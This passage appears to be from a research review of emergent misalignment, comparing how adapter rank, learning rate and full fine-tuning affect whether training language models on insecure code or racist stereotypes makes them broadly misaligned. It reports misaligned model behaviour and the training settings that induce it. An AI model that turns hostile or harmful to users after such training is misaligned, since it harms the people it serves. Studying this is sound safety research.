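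Results from OpenAI's models could show whether full fine-tuning on insecure code is safer in general, but researchers disagree about how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, say it changes all the weights. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* says it certainly uses some method that trains few parameters, while acknowledging uncertainty about which one.

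If Costa and Vicente are right, full fine-tuning does not generally protect against broad misalignment. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, its average alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100, and GPT-4o's fell from 93 to 68. Training on secure code lowered neither score. With rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 93 to 61 and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 89 to 54. Training on secure code also lowered both Qwen scores, but by less. Because the two methods were tested on different models, these scores can't be used to tell which method is riskier.

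Other models show little misalignment even when trained with an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter on Gemma-2-27B, and the share of insecure code in the model's answers to coding requests rose from about 10% to 21%. But only 1.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance. The model seems to have learned the narrow skill of writing insecure code without much change in its character. The limited-capacity hypothesis does not explain this on its own.

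*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with an adapter on a single layer, so the effect needs very little capacity. This result is compatible with the hypothesis that low rank makes broad misalignment more likely, but it does not show that extra capacity would have prevented it.

### Why the rank results conflict

The studies that varied rank found a peak, a fall, a rise and no clear change.

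| Study | Model | Training data | Learning rate | What happened as rank rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | Not varied | Peak of about 2% misaligned near rank 50 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 0.00001 | Fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 0.000003 | Rose from 0% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 64 |
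| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Insecure code | 0.00001 | Stayed at or below about 2% |
| Gulati and Raval | Gemma3-4B | Racist stereotypes | 0.0002 | Score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256 |

The training data could explain why Gemma3-4B moved in the opposite direction to Qwen2.5-32B. Racist stereotypes are themselves harmful text, so an adapter that learns to produce them better may become more harmful, whereas a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile in conversation. Training Qwen2.5-32B adapters of different ranks on bad medical advice would test this explanation. But the data cannot explain why Cundy's results differ from those of Drake and Eberstadt, or why a lower learning rate reversed the order of ranks 1 and 64.

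The low-rank peak on insecure code depends on model size, since the smaller Qwen models did not show it. Steering towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code in the 32B model but not in the 7B model, so training was less likely to push the 7B model towards the persona. Smaller models can still become broadly misaligned, as the 7B model did after full fine-tuning on medical advice and as the even smaller Gemma3-4B did.

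The studies score misalignment differently, so the sizes of their effects are hard to compare. Gulati and Raval scored the worst of three answers, which raises the score even if the model is no more misaligned. At rank 128, their average was 71 with this method and 55 when they averaged all three answers. Their score also combines how often answers are harmful with how harmful they are, whereas the Qwen studies count answers past a threshold. Excluding code answers from the misaligned count probably exaggerates the decline at high ranks on insecure code. The rate that Drake and Eberstadt measured fell about eightfold between ranks 1 and 64 as a share of all answers, but about fivefold as a share of prose answers.

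Learning rate is the only one of these differences shown to reverse the result by itself, with the same model, data and scoring. It could also contribute to the rise in Gemma3-4B, where a rank-8 adapter may have learned less than a rank-256 one in a single pass through 1,500 examples.

The scaling factor can have a similar effect. Under the α/√r scaling that Drake and Eberstadt used, fixing α at 64 makes the factor eight times larger at rank 1 than at rank 64, while setting α = 2r makes it eight times smaller. Some experiments change several settings at once. Rao and colleagues, for example, used a single rank-1 adapter with α = 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002 in one setup, and rank-32 adapters throughout the model with α = 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001 in another. Any difference between two such models could come from rank, scaling, learning rate or the number of adapted layers.

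To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would need to train adapters of each rank, and a fully fine-tuned model, to the same loss on held-out examples of the training task. Training with several random seeds at each rank would show whether the differences exceed normal variation between runs. Asking questions that require prose would keep the models from answering in code, which can hide misalignment. If the low-rank adapters still showed more misalignment, limited capacity would be a much stronger explanation than it is now.
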